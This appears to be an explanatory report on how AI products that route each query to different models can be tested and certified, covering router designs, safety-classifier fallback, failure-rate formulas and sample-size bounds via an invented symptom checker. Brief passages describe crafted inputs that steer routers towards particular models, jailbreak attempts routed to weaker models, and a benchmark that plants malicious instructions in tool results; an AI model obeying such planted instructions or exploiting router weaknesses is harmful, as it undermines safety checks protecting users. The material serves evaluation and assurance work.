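# Certifying AI products that route each query to a different model

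## What a routed AI product is and what a certificate covers

A routed product is an AI product that a company sells under one name, in which software called the router chooses which model answers each query. "Model" here means a large language model, the trained system that writes the text. The models the router can choose from form the model pool. A route is one path a query can take through the product, ending in a particular model with particular settings.

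Suppose two people used Claude Fable 5, an AI product from Anthropic, on its launch day in June 2026. One asked for help with a spreadsheet, and the Fable 5 model answered. The other asked what an abnormal liver test might mean. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens each query for risky subjects, would probably have flagged that question as biology, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would have answered it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8 in this way. The company told users about every switch and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions included one. Both people used the product called Fable 5, but a safety test of the Fable 5 model alone would have had little bearing on the answer about the liver test.

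### Why companies route, and how many do

Companies route queries mostly to save money. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, explain that a company wastes computing if it sends simple questions to a powerful model, but gets poor answers if it sends hard ones to a small model. The problem became acute in 2026, when AI agents began to work for hours and call expensive models repeatedly. Goldman (2026), in *Why every company wants an AI model router right now*, cites a survey in which 62% of organisations said an unexpected AI bill had materially altered a business decision in the past year. Companies told Goldman that routing cuts the cost of running models by double-digit percentages, in some cases up to 30%.

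Speed is another reason, since small models usually respond faster, though a badly chosen one can take longer to do the same work. Routing can also raise quality because models have different strengths, and Moslem and Kelleher conclude that a well-designed router can outperform the best single model in its pool. Routing can also lower quality, however. In 2026 the network company Cloudflare released a router that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, as reported in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the router cost a third as much as sending everything to Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten points lower. Many customers would accept that trade-off, though it is less clear that they should for medical questions.

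Fallback is a form of routing used for safety and reliability. It hands a query to another model when a safety check, a fault or a usage limit rules out the first, as with the liver question. Fallback also protects a business if it loses a supplier. The head of the software company Dataiku told Goldman about a chief information officer who learned late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might be gone by Monday. A cascade instead tries a cheap model first and passes the query to another only if the first answer looks inadequate.

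By late 2026 routing was a standard feature of new products. The coding platform Replit announced its version in August (Replit, *Intelligent Model Routing*, 2026). OpenAI's personal assistants, called Dots, choose models automatically and can switch between them for different parts of one task (Sood, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, November 2026). The payments company Stripe agreed to pay more than $8 billion for OpenRouter, a marketplace that had 8 million users and 400 models in May (Mills, *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, 2026).

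None of this is a count of routed products. The nearest figure comes from the monitoring company Datadog, which found that 69% of companies ran three or more models in production (Knowles, 2026, *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures*). But a company can run three models in three separate products without a router. The chief executive of Not Diamond, which sells routers, told Goldman in August that most companies still sent everything to the most powerful model, though he has an interest in saying so because those companies are potential customers. Still, the large vendors were probably well ahead of most of their clients in using routers.

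### Evaluation, audit, certification and approval

There are several ways to get assurance about a product, and people often confuse their names. An evaluation measures what a model or product does on a set of inputs. The result, such as "wrong on 3% of these questions", does not establish whether 3% is acceptable.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies use for this work, defines an audit as gathering relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. The subject can be a product or the way a company manages its work. Assessments also differ by who carries them out. A maker that examines its own product carries out a first-party assessment, and so does an outside consultant under the maker's control. Buyers and users are the second party, and ISO/IEC also counts regulators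 as second parties when they act to protect consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

Certification is a formal statement that a product meets stated criteria. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, a 2024 report from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), adopts a definition in which the statement must come from an independent body, so nobody can certify a system without an independent evaluation first. Regulatory approval is certification that the law requires before a product is sold. NTIA treats it as a kind of licensing, considers it impractical to require for all AI systems, and reports a concern that it would favour large companies already in the market.

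All four assume that the product tested is the same as the product sold. This is nearly true of a kettle, because the laboratory tests one and the certificate covers the million like it that the factory makes. The standards bodies first compiled their vocabulary for traditional manufactured goods, but their current definitions are broader. The "object" of an assessment may be a product, a process, a design, a system or any combination of these, so the vocabulary allows a body to certify a routed product. The body does have to say what the object is, such as one model, the router, or the router together with every model in its pool. The answer is the scope of approval, meaning the models, router settings and uses that a certificate or approval covers.

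The independent testing company Vals AI ran into this problem with Fable 5 and published two scores for it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions the classifiers blocked, and 56% when every blocked question counted as a failure. Both scores are correct, but they describe different systems, and a reader who sees only "Claude Fable 5" beside a score cannot tell which system was tested. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) adds that testing with the classifiers off would not help, because the public cannot get that version, and that any score with the classifiers on may go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes them.

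### Three kinds of change

Two answers from one product can come from different models for three reasons, which we call selection, router change and pool change. These have very different consequences for a certificate.

A router selects a model for each prompt by applying a fixed rule to a fixed pool of models. Microsoft sells a router to software developers, and *Model router* gives a simplified description of its rule. The router estimates how well each model would handle a prompt. In "Quality" mode it selects the best model. In "Balanced" mode it selects the cheapest model within a small margin of the best, for example 1% to 2%, and in "Cost" mode it widens the margin to perhaps 5% or 6%. Suppose three models have expected quality of 100, 99 and 95 for a prompt, and each is cheaper than the one before. Quality mode selects the model with 100, Balanced mode the one with 99 and Cost mode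 the one with 95. The ranking may be different for the next prompt, so the same rule may select a different model.

A product that routes queries among several models has a fixed design as long as the routing rule and the models stay the same, even if different users get different models. Write $r(x)$ for the model that the router picks for query $x$. The product's answer to $x$ is then the answer that model $r(x)$ gives. Models choose their words partly at random, so "fixed" means that the probability of each answer to a given query stays the same. A tester can put a sample of queries through the complete product, and the result will hold as long as real queries resemble the sample. If users begin to ask harder questions, the share of traffic that each model handles will shift, and the failure rate may shift with it, even though the design has not changed.

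A router change replaces the rule $r$ with a new rule, because someone has retrained the router or changed one of its settings. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it rewrote the written principles behind its biology classifier and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about lab results were among those that benefited, so the person with the liver test would now probably get an answer from Fable 5 itself, which is likely better for them. But evidence from the old routes applies only to queries that still go to the same model, because for the other queries, the earlier tests measured a model that no longer answers them.

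A Microsoft customer can change the router just by switching from Quality to Cost mode, and the change takes effect within about five minutes. Some routers also learn from use. Moslem and Kelleher describe methods that continuously adjust the routing rule as queries come in, so there is no release date that would prompt anyone to test again.

A pool change adds, removes, replaces or updates a model. The same August announcement includes one: blocked queries now went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which had received them in June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another in November, an upgrade of the main model, Fable, to version 5.2. After a replacement or update like these, a new model or version answers every query on the affected route, even if the router has not changed. Adding a model usually means changing the router too, because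 the addition is pointless if the router never picks the new model.

Fable got a new number, but Microsoft's router shows that a pool of models can change without one. In December 2025, Microsoft's documentation, *Model router*, tied each version to a fixed set of models, and only a newer version could add new ones. By June 2026, Microsoft had dropped that rule for the current version, which it now updates in place "without changing the version identifier". The version dated 18 November 2025 therefore included a model dated 24 April 2026.

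A larger refresh followed in the summer. Microsoft (2026) announced that the pool had gained Claude Opus 4.8 and variants of GPT-5.6, and InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) lists four models that left it. Customers on the default settings received these changes automatically. InfoQ quoted the cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis as saying that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." The API, the interface through which a customer's software sends queries, can stay identical while the new models refuse different requests and fail in different ways.

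A pool change can also affect queries that never reach the new model. The maximum prompt length that Microsoft's router can reliably accept depends on the smallest limit among its models, so adding a model with a lower limit reduces that maximum for every query.

Customers can keep the pool nearly stable by restricting the router to a list of models they choose. New models then stay out until the customer adds them. Microsoft also keeps two older versions of the router "frozen", with four and eight models. It adds no new models to these versions, but they can presumably still shrink, because InfoQ reports that gpt-5-chat, one of the eight, has reached end of life.

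### An invented example: the symptom checker

This report uses an invented symptom-checking assistant as its running example. A user describes their symptoms, and the assistant advises them to seek emergency care, see a doctor or manage the problem at home. Its pool holds two models: A, which is large, slow and expensive, and B, which is small, fast and cheap. The router estimates how difficult each message is, then sends messages above a set threshold to A and the rest to B. If A is out of service, or if the user has used up a daily allowance of answers from A, B answers everything. The most serious failure is telling someone who needs urgent care that they can wait.

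Selection gives B to someone with a runny nose and A to someone with a tight chest and an aching left arm. If the maker raises the threshold to save money, that is a router change, and some messages that used to go to A will go to B. If the maker replaces B with a newer small model, that is a pool change.

Even before anything changes, the product has more routes than models. B receives easy messages when the router chooses it and hard ones by fallback when A is unavailable. Suppose a tester checks A on hard messages and B on easy ones, and both do well. B is still untested on hard messages, such as the one from the person with the tight chest, which B would have to answer if that person had used up the day's allowance.

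Suppose an independent body certifies the symptom checker in January. In February the maker raises the threshold, and in March it replaces B. The name, the app and the certificate on the website all look the same. For the certificate to still be evidence about the product in March, what should the certifier have tested in January, what should the maker have recorded since, and what had to stay fixed?

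## How routers choose a model and how well they choose

The tests that the certifier should have run on the symptom checker in January depend on how its router works. Moslem and Kelleher sort routers by when they decide, what information they use, and how they turn it into a decision. Timing is probably the most useful of these to an assessor, because a router can only use information that exists when it decides. Some routers decide before any model has answered, some decide after a first attempt, and others switch models because of a quota or an outage, regardless of the query. Products often combine these designs, as the symptom checker does.

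### Predicting quality from the query

A predictive router takes in the query, estimates how well each model would answer it, and weighs the estimates against cost. It decides before any model has written a word. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, give a decision rule that shows the general form. Their router also chooses how long the answer may be, but without that part the rule is

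$$r(x) = \arg\max_{m}\ \big[(1-\mu)\,\hat{Q}(x,m) - \mu\,\hat{C}(x,m)\big]$$

Here $\hat{Q}(x,m)$ is the predicted quality of model $m$'s answer to query $x$, and $\hat{C}(x,m)$ is its predicted cost, both on a scale from about 0 to 1. The operator sets $\mu$, also between 0 and 1, according to how much cost matters. The router computes the bracketed expression for every model and picks the model with the highest result.

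With two models the rule becomes a threshold. The symptom checker sends a message to A only if

$$\hat{Q}(x,A) - \hat{Q}(x,B) > \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\,\big[\hat{C}(x,A) - \hat{C}(x,B)\big]$$

The left side is how much better A is likely to do, which is one way to define the difficulty of a message. Suppose an answer from A costs 0.5, an answer from B costs 0.1, and the maker sets $\mu$ to 0.2. The router then picks A only if its prediction for A is more than 0.10 higher than for B. For the runny nose it predicts 0.98 for A and 0.96 for B, so B answers. For the tight chest it predicts 0.95 and 0.70, so A answers. If the maker raises $\mu$ to 0.4 to save money, the threshold rises to about 0.27. The gap of 0.25 for the tight chest is then too small, so that message goes to B, even though neither the router's predictions nor the models have changed.

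The rule is only as good as its predictions, and makers get these in different ways. RouteLLM, one of the systems in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, uses people's votes on pairs of answers to learn how likely a strong model is to beat a weak one on a given query. UniRoute groups similar past queries and measures each model's error rate in every group. It then sends a new query to the model with the lowest cost-adjusted error in the group the query most resembles. Makers can add a model without retraining the router. But every query in a group gets the same model, so if "pressure in my chest after dinner" lands in a group that is mostly about indigestion, it will go to whichever model is the best value for indigestion queries.

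Simple methods can make cruder mistakes. TrueFoundry, which sells a router, reports that its product kept 98% of the quality of Claude Opus 5 on academic test sets at 69% lower cost, but acknowledges that its free classifier responds to the form of a prompt rather than its difficulty. "My left arm feels heavy" would look easy because it is short, even though it can be a symptom of a heart attack.

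A single quality score also treats a point lost on a cover letter the same as a point lost on a question about chest pain. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that tries to address this by including stakes among the four things it scores. It weighs expected quality against the cost of the text each model processes. However, the classifier has to judge the stakes from the words of the request, and people do not always know that their symptoms are serious.

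### Cascades

In a cascade, the cheap model answers first. A checker scores the answer, and if the score falls below a set threshold, the query goes to a stronger model. FrugalGPT, which Moslem and Kelleher also describe, works through a fixed list of models in this way. A small language model scores each answer for reliability, and each step has its own threshold.

The checker has more information than a predictive router because it receives both the query and an attempted answer. However, a hard query requires the system to generate two answers, and the user waits for both.

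A cascade relies on its checker to catch the cheap model's bad answers. Moslem and Kelleher report that Chuang and colleagues compared eight ways of measuring a model's uncertainty and found that self-reported confidence, the most obvious check, matched correctness poorly. Methods that used the probabilities the model assigned to its own words did better, as did small classifiers trained to detect errors. Chuang and colleagues also found that small models could match large ones on the 20% of queries where the small models were most confident, but a cascade that sent the other 80% to a large model would not save much money.

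CP-Router, another system in the survey, works on multiple-choice questions and checks the probability a model gives each option. The symptom checker's task fits this form because it has three possible recommendations. Suppose B gives a probability of 70% to managing the problem at home, 25% to seeing a doctor and 5% to emergency care. The system keeps every option above a cut-off that its makers calibrated on earlier questions, say 20%. Two options remain, so the question goes to A. If B instead gives 97% to managing the problem at home, only that option remains and the system uses B's answer, even if it is wrong.

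Cascades are more reliable when a program can check the answer. Vercel's *Cost-aware model routing through AI Gateway*, a guide for software developers, recommends passing a query on only when the cheap model's answer fails a verifiable check. A program can check computer code by running it to see whether it works. For medical advice, a program can confirm that B chose one of the three permitted recommendations, but not that B chose the correct one.

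### Safety classifiers that trigger fallback

A safety classifier has a narrower task than a predictive router. It estimates the probability that a query belongs to a risky class, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold, a different model answers. The classifier usually runs before the main model responds, although some systems also screen the answer. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable work broadly like this.

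If the classifier misses a risky query, the main model answers something its maker did not want it to answer. If the classifier flags a harmless query, the user gets the fallback model, which may be less capable. Lowering the threshold for flagging a query reduces misses but increases false alarms, so an assessor needs both error rates at the threshold the maker actually uses.

Those rates also depend on where the test queries come from. Zhang and colleagues' router contains a small classifier that estimates whether a query is security-sensitive, meaning that a good answer would refuse a harmful request or resist a malicious instruction. On queries from the same sources as its training data, it recognised 99.6% of the security-sensitive ones. On queries from nine new sources, it recognised 74.2% of the security-sensitive ones and classified 86.7% of the ordinary ones correctly. This classifier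 adjusts a weight rather than triggering a fallback, but a fallback classifier trained the same way would presumably have similar trouble. A maker could therefore truthfully advertise 99.6% even though a buyer with unusual users might get closer to 74%.

### Usage limits and outages

The last design chooses a model based on a count, a bill or an error message, and ignores the content of the query. Cloudflare's developer documentation describes quotas on requests and spending, set per customer key and per period, that trigger a switch to a fallback when someone exceeds them. The router makes the switch for a quota before it sends the query, and for an outage after the first model has failed to respond.

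Routers also have to handle prompts that exceed a model's length limit. LiteLLM, which makes routing software, surveyed other products and found that they usually send the prompt anyway, wait for the error and try again with a model that has a higher limit. LiteLLM's own router estimates the prompt's length first and rules out models whose limits are too low.

Usage-limit rules rarely misfire because they only count messages. But they override any match the router had made between hard questions and strong models, for example when someone with a tight chest has used up the day's allowance. The messages they affect are also unlikely to be a random sample, since people who are very ill or very worried may well send more messages than others and so reach the limit more often.

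Testers can also easily miss this route. If they open a fresh account for each test case, they will never exhaust an allowance, and they may never see an outage. To test the route, someone has to switch A off and send the hard messages to B.

### Information that arrives after the choice

Cloudflare released Auto Router as a public beta, and InfoQ reports that practitioners questioned how it would keep track of the stakes through a long agent session. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, such as a search engine or a database. Bie (2026) notes in *Routing agent traffic is really three decisions* that a chat turn is one call to a model, whereas an agent may make hundreds as it plans, calls a tool, gets the result and plans again. Most of these calls are easy, such as filling in a form for a tool or answering yes or no, and a router that considers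 each call separately will send most of them to a cheap model.

A router can miss the stakes of a query when they appeared earlier in the conversation and the current message does not repeat them. LiteLLM gives the example of a user who asks for a plan to redesign part of a program and then writes "Yes, go ahead". A classifier that receives only the latest message may rate it as simple, although it authorises a lot of work. When LiteLLM also gave its classifier the previous three turns, accuracy on follow-up messages rose from 14% to 78%, according to the company's own figures, which still leaves more than one in five rated wrongly. TrueFoundry, more cautiously, classifies each turn again but lets a conversation move only to a stronger class of model.

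The stakes can also appear only in a tool result. Suppose the symptom checker can look up a user's medical records, and someone asks, "Has my blood test come back?" The router rates this as easy and chooses B. The record then shows a potassium level high enough to stop the heart. Better judgement would not have helped the router when it chose, because someone with a normal result would have sent the same words. The router computes $r(x)$ from the query $x$ before the tool result $z$ exists, so $r(x)$ has to be the same for every possible $z$.

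The remedy is for the router to choose again after the tool result arrives, with that result included in its input. Not every product does this. LiteLLM's router has a setting that classifies only new requests from the user and skips the steps in between, which saves time and money. With that setting, B would read the potassium result and write the reply. Even TrueFoundry's upward-only rule helps only if the router separately classifies the turn containing the tool result.

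An assessor of an agent therefore needs to know how often the router chooses a model and what information it receives each time. The assessor can't learn either from a statement such as "The router considers stakes."

### Scoring safety separately from quality

A router can also choose badly because it predicts the wrong thing. RouteLLM and similar systems learn which answer people prefer, not which model will refuse a dangerous request. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin tested such routers in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025). One router sent all coding and mathematics queries to the strongest model, even when a simpler one would have been enough, but sent attempts to get around safety training to weaker models. Crafted inputs can also steer some routers towards a particular model, so attackers may target the router itself.

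Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that risky queries should not always go to the strongest model. They ran nearly 39,000 queries through 12 openly downloadable models and ranked the models separately for usefulness and security. Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model from Cisco, came first for security but ninth for usefulness. Qwen3.5-27B, which is more than three times as large, came fourth for usefulness and ninth for security. The best answer length also differed between usefulness and security. One model's usefulness kept rising until it was allowed about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), while its security peaked at 120, probably because refusals are short.

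Their solution, called SCRouter, makes two predictions for each model and blends them:

$$\hat{Q}(x,m) = (1-w(x))\,\hat{U}(x,m) + w(x)\,\hat{S}(x,m)$$

$\hat{U}$ is predicted usefulness, $\hat{S}$ is predicted security, and $w(x)$ is the small classifier's estimate that the query is security-sensitive. The blended score then goes into the cost rule given earlier. For a recipe request, $w$ should be near 0, so the score depends mostly on predicted usefulness. For a poison recipe request, $w$ should be near 1, so the score depends mostly on predicted security.

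Zhang and colleagues scored routers on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is an oracle, a perfect router that always makes the best choice. SCRouter scored 60.9 and the best existing router, R2-Router, scored 48.0. Most of the gain came from security-sensitive queries, where SCRouter scored 72.0 and R2-Router 39.1. When the researchers used a single model to predict both usefulness and security, SCRouter's overall score fell by 11 points, more than when they removed any other part.

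All the routers did worse on unfamiliar queries. On security-sensitive queries from new sources, SCRouter's score fell to 47.3 and R2-Router's fell to 0.3, which is close to random. Several other routers did worse than random. These are research systems, and commercial routers may do better or worse, but a good average score on familiar queries does not guarantee sensible choices on unfamiliar, security-sensitive ones. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe SCRouter as a way to manage cost, not as a safety guarantee.

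Random choice is also a weak baseline, because a company without a router would realistically choose one good model and use it for every query.

### Comparing a router with one good model

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compared routers with a single good model and found that the result depends heavily on how researchers pick that model. They can pick whichever model did best on the test, which gives the single model the benefit of hindsight. Or they can pick it beforehand using only the training data, as a company would have to do.

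Bhatti and Vaddina used published results from HELM Safety, a benchmark in which 44 models had responded to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. AI judges had marked the responses, and the measure of harm is the share of requests that got a harmful answer. Bhatti and Vaddina drew 200 random pools each of two, three and five models, and also used the full pool of 44. For each pool, they trained a router to predict from the text of a request how likely each model was to give a harmful answer, and to choose the model with the lowest risk. Training also set how much the router relied on predictions for individual requests versus each model's average. They then tested each router on categories of request left out of its training data.

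| Models in the pool | Best single model, chosen with hindsight | Best single model, chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

At every pool size, the router beats the model chosen fairly, by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points, but loses to the model chosen with hindsight. Both comparisons use the same router and requests.

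The 0.0% in the bottom row shows why the title refers to false floors. In each test, at least one of the 44 models happened to give no harmful answers to that set of requests. The comparison used such a model, chosen in hindsight, so no router could beat it. Across all 393 requests, even the safest model gave harmful answers to 3.3%.

Choosing the single model with hindsight raises its score much more when the test requests are unfamiliar. In a related run, Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so the training and test requests came from the same categories. Hindsight then added only 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points to the single model's score, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 when they held out whole categories. With random splits, the router beat even the model chosen with hindsight.

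The router was worse at predicting risk in new categories. Given one harmful and one harmless case, it assigned the higher risk to the harmful one about 86% of the time when the categories were familiar, but only 65% when they were new. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

With unfamiliar requests, the router's small advantage over the fairly chosen model also means less than it seems to, because the router mostly just chose one model. The median difference between the two was zero. In 82% to 91% of the tests, the router sent every request to the same model that a fair choice would have picked. Most of the gain in the other tests came from choosing a different model, based on average predicted risk, and using it for all requests.

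The researchers examined 96 cascades. Only 16 produced less harm than the best fairly chosen alternative at the same planned budget. The reduction was at most 0.47 percentage points, and six of the 16 cost more than planned. Thirteen of the 16 were as useful as the alternative, but for 12 of those 13, the reduction in harm came from the cheap model itself, not from passing harder queries to another model.

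For agents, Bhatti and Vaddina used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in tool results. Even a perfect router that had to choose before the task began would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the safest model in the benchmark was already close to perfect, leaving a router little to improve. The researchers say the main gap in their evidence is the lack of a natural set of results in which several models had serious and different weaknesses. They also found no study that tested switching models halfway through a task under attack. Such a study cannot rely on old logs, because a different model would have taken different steps and received different tool results.

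The hindsight effect varies widely in size. It can never be negative, since the best model in hindsight is at least as good on the test as one chosen earlier. But it was large in only one of seven chat-style data sets, HELM Safety, and only three of the seven passed the statistical test that the researchers had fixed in advance. Much of the HELM effect came from copyright requests. For pools of two models, removing those requests cut the difference between held-out categories and random splits from 4.1 percentage points to 1.1. The effect also depended on the choice of judge. With all 44 models, it shrank from 11.3 points to 1.2 when only one of the two AI judges did the marking. LLMRouterBench, a large benchmark for routers, picks its single best model with hindsight, but this made no difference at the full pool of 20 models.

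The software company Manifest reached a similar view from experience. It no longer believes in routing and now recommends a single well-tested model for most uses (Perez, 2026, *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours*). But Manifest still sells a service that redirects failed calls, so a customer who follows this advice may have a fallback route to test.

### What an assessor should ask for

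*False Floors* means that an assessor should ask what the maker compared its router with before accepting the claim "our router makes the product safer." The paper concerns routers that try to reduce harm, so it does not show that routing fails to save money. Bhatti and Vaddina propose that the maker state which categories of query the test leaves out of training, fix the comparison model before seeing any test results, and report any comparison with hindsight separately. The maker would then publish the result for each query so that others can redo the calculation.

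For the symptom checker, the natural baseline is A answering every message. The maker might train the router on messages about colds, rashes, injuries and stomach trouble, then test it on messages about the heart, a topic absent from its training. If urgent cases still reach A, or if B handles them just as well, the maker has evidence that the router copes with unfamiliar topics. If the product misses more emergencies than A would alone, the certifier can decide whether the savings make that acceptable. The product would probably do better on a random sample of last month's messages, but that test would mainly show how it handles familiar topics.

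The comparison may also show that the router sends almost every query to one model. In that case, the maker should consider dropping the router. A router that rarely changes the answer brings little benefit, but each extra route still needs testing, and a product with one model is much easier to certify.

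## Calculating the failure rate of a routed product

If the maker of the symptom checker keeps both models, the certifier needs a failure rate for the whole product. Testing the finished product on a sample of real messages would give that rate, but only for the router setting used in the test. To predict the failure rate at a new threshold, the certifier has to consider separately what users ask, which model the router sends each message to, and how well each model answers.

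### The formula and a worked example

Software engineers calculate reliability from an operational profile, a list of the demands that users make of a program and how often they make each one. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the standard formula, which adds up the probabilities of all the demands on which the program fails. Two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because they ask it for different things. Zhao also counts routing as part of the configuration under assessment, and a second sum makes its role explicit:

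$$F = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{m} r(m \mid x)\, h(m, x)$$

$F$ is the product's failure rate. $p(x)$ is the share of queries that are of type $x$, $r(m \mid x)$ is the share of those queries that go to model $m$, and $h(m,x)$ is how often model $m$ fails on them. Multiplying the three gives the probability that the next query is of type $x$, goes to model $m$ and gets a bad answer. $r(m \mid x)$ has to include queries that reach a model because of an outage or a used-up allowance.

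Suppose 95% of the symptom checker's messages are ordinary and 5% are urgent. A failure is advice that a panel of doctors would judge unsafe, and the models fail at these rates:

| Model | Ordinary messages | Urgent messages |
|---|---|---|
| A (large) | 0.1% | 1% |
| B (small) | 0.2% | 10% |

B gets 70% of the ordinary messages. If the router works well and sends B only 10% of the urgent ones, then

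$$F = 0.95\,(0.3 \times 0.1\% + 0.7 \times 0.2\%) + 0.05\,(0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\%) \approx 0.26\%$$

If the router works badly and sends 90% of the urgent messages to B, the second bracket rises from 1.9% to 9.1%, and the product fails on 0.62% of messages.

### Why averaging the models' scores goes wrong

An easy but unreliable shortcut is to test each model separately on a representative set of messages, then average the two failure rates, weighted by each model's share of traffic. The maker can get these shares from its bills. On this mix of messages, A fails 0.145% of the time and B 0.69%. B answers 67% of all messages with the good router, which gives an average of 0.51%, and 71% with the bad router, which gives 0.53%.

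| Urgent messages that go to B | True failure rate | Average by traffic share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26% | 0.51% |
| 90% | 0.62% | 0.53% |

The average is about double the true failure rate for the good router and too low for the bad one. The true rate more than doubles from the good router to the bad one, but the average hardly changes because urgent messages are so rare that sending most of them to the wrong model barely affects B's share of the traffic.

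The missing piece is the covariance between routing and failure. Write $\bar r_m$ for model $m$'s share of all traffic and $\bar h_m$ for its failure rate on all traffic. Then

$$F = \sum_m \bar r_m \bar h_m + \sum_m \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(r(m \mid x),\, h(m,x)\big)$$

The first sum is the shortcut. The second is negative when the router tends to avoid sending models the messages they handle badly, and positive when it tends to send them those messages. It lowers the failure rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the good router and raises it by almost 0.1 for the bad one. It would be zero if the router chose models at random, but a commercial router has to choose based on the query to be worth buying.

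The same error can occur within a single type of message. "Urgent" covers both crushing chest pain and "My left arm feels heavy", which a crude router may rate as easy. Suppose most of the urgent messages that reach B are ones that look easy, and B fails on 40% of the urgent messages it receives, compared with 10% of urgent messages in general. The good router's product then fails on 0.41% of messages instead of 0.26%. The certifier should therefore measure B on the messages that the router sends to it.

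### What each figure could certify

Suppose the certifier accepts a failure rate of up to 0.6%. The product with the good router passes at 0.26% and the one with the bad router fails at 0.62%, but both would pass if the certifier used the traffic-share average. That average would be correct if the routers chose models at random, so it can't support a certificate for either product.

The 0.26% figure can support a certificate only for these models, this mix of messages and this router setting. If the maker raises the threshold in February, the certifier has no grounds to assume the rate is still 0.26%.

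A certifier who wants a figure that survives router changes can assume that every message goes to whichever model is worse at it:

$$F \le \sum_x p(x)\, \max_m h(m,x) = 0.95 \times 0.2\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 0.69\%$$

No router that chooses between A and B can have a higher failure rate than this, so the bound still holds after February's threshold change and on any day when A is out of service and B answers everything. It stops applying in March, when the maker replaces B. The bound also assumes that B is at least as likely as A to fail on every individual message. If A fails on some messages that B gets right, a router could happen to send each message to a model that fails on it whenever there is one, and the rate could reach 0.84%, the sum of the two models' rates. The certifier can allow for this by sending each test message to both models and counting a failure if either answer is bad.

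The drawback of this bound is that it ignores how good the router is. The product that actually fails on 0.26% of messages has to be certified as if it failed on 0.69%, so it can't be certified under a limit of 0.6%. The maker can pass only by improving B, even if B almost never receives an urgent message.

A compromise is to certify a range of router settings. If the certificate requires that B gets at most 20% of urgent messages, and the calculation uses the worst case for ordinary ones, the bound falls to 0.33%. The maker can then adjust the router within that range, but someone has to check after release that it stays there. Calculating the bound under this cap also requires B's failure rate on the urgent messages it actually receives, for the reason the heavy arm illustrates.

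### How many trials a claim needs

The example treats the failure rates as known, but a certifier has to estimate them, often from a test in which nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is $u$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-u)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

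Medical researchers use the same calculation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact form for small trials of new treatments. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff follow regulatory guidance in using $3/n$ for side effects that no trial patient had. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies exact bounds of this kind to the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. In its example, the model gave no harmful answers at one randomness setting and four at a higher one. Testing one route may therefore reveal little about another route that uses the same model with different settings.

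Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if the plan allows for one failure. A product that fails on 0.05% of messages, half the limit, would pass the zero-failure test only 22% of the time, so a maker may prefer a larger test that allows a few failures. The certifier has to fix the size of that test in advance, because otherwise the maker can keep testing until the results happen to pass.

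Rare routes are much harder to test. In the good router's product, urgent messages that go to B are 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, of traffic. An assessor sending ordinary traffic through the product would need about 600,000 queries to get 3,000 of these messages, while an assessor who can call B directly needs only 3,000. In this example, even 30 urgent messages sent straight to B would produce at least one failure 96% of the time.

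An assessor can test B with less computation even without bypassing the router. An assessor with enough urgent messages could send 30,000 of them through the product, and about 3,000 would reach B. It would be better if the maker let the assessor run the router alone on a large set of messages, which takes little computation because no model has to write an answer, and then send B only the messages the router chose for it. This also solves the problem that the urgent messages B receives differ from urgent messages in general.

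All of these figures assume independent trials. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Suppose a tester writes 30 medical cases and rewords each one 100 times. If results within a case have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction makes the 3,000 trials equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and seeing no failures then shows only that the failure rate is below about 5%. Rewording does not replace adding more cases, but it is still useful because models can be very sensitive to it. Zhao cites a study in which changes of prompt format alone moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

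Graders also miss failures. If the grader catches only 80% of bad answers, 3,000 clean trials support a limit of 0.125%, not 0.1%. If a certifier bounds each of the four cells in the symptom checker's table separately and puts the bounds into the formula, any of the four could be wrong. To keep 95% confidence overall, each cell needs about 4,400 clean trials instead of 3,000.

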